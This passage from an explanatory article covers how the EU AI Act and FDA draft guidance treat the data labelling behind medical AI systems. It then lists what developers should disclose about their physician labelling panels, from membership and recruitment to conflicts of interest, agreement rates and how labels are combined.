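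The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. It requires their data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and it includes labelling among the practices that developers must manage. "Representative" refers to the people the system will be used on, so a developer could arguably comply with data from a good cross-section of patients even if all the labellers worked at one hospital. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

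The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers how they established the reference standard, what expertise the people who labelled the data had, and how disagreements were resolved. These are good questions to ask about a panel, but FDA guidance isn't legally binding. A general chatbot may fall outside both the FDA's device rules and the EU's high-risk category, and what manufacturers tell a regulator doesn't automatically become public.

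### What a developer should publish

OpenAI and Microsoft publish little more than the number of physicians and countries on their panels. Fuller disclosure could identify individuals, since a table by country and specialty would expose the opinions of a panel's only cardiologist in Malawi. Developers can merge small groups in what they publish and let approved researchers see the rest under a confidentiality agreement. With that precaution, they should publish:

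- **The population the panel is meant to represent.** Without this, nobody can check whether the panel is representative.
- **The number of people and judgements from each group**, by profession, specialty, seniority, workplace, language and country of current practice. A few busy reviewers can outweigh hundreds of others, and a long list of countries can hide a panel that works mostly in one.
- **How members were recruited, paid and screened**, and how many people declined. Weighting can't correct for a selection effect that nobody knows about.
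- **Members' financial interests.** Specialists who earn money from a procedure may recommend it more often.
- **Who took part in training, testing or both.** A good test result means less if the testers also taught the model what they wanted.
- **The instructions, rating forms and fixed rules**, and whether a language model drafted the criteria. Otherwise, users may mistake a company's length limit or another model's habits for clinical judgement.
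- **How often members agreed before any discussion**, for each type of question. This shows where a confident answer hides a divided panel.
- **The rule for combining labels, any weights and the effective sample size.** In the example of systems X and Y, readers could then see that the verdict depended mostly on 20 people.
- **The individual labels**, with codes in place of names and broad information about each person. Researchers could apply different weights and see which verdicts change.
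- **How each version of the model answers questions on which the panel was closely divided.** Training can turn a narrow majority into a nearly fixed answer, and the next version may take the other side.
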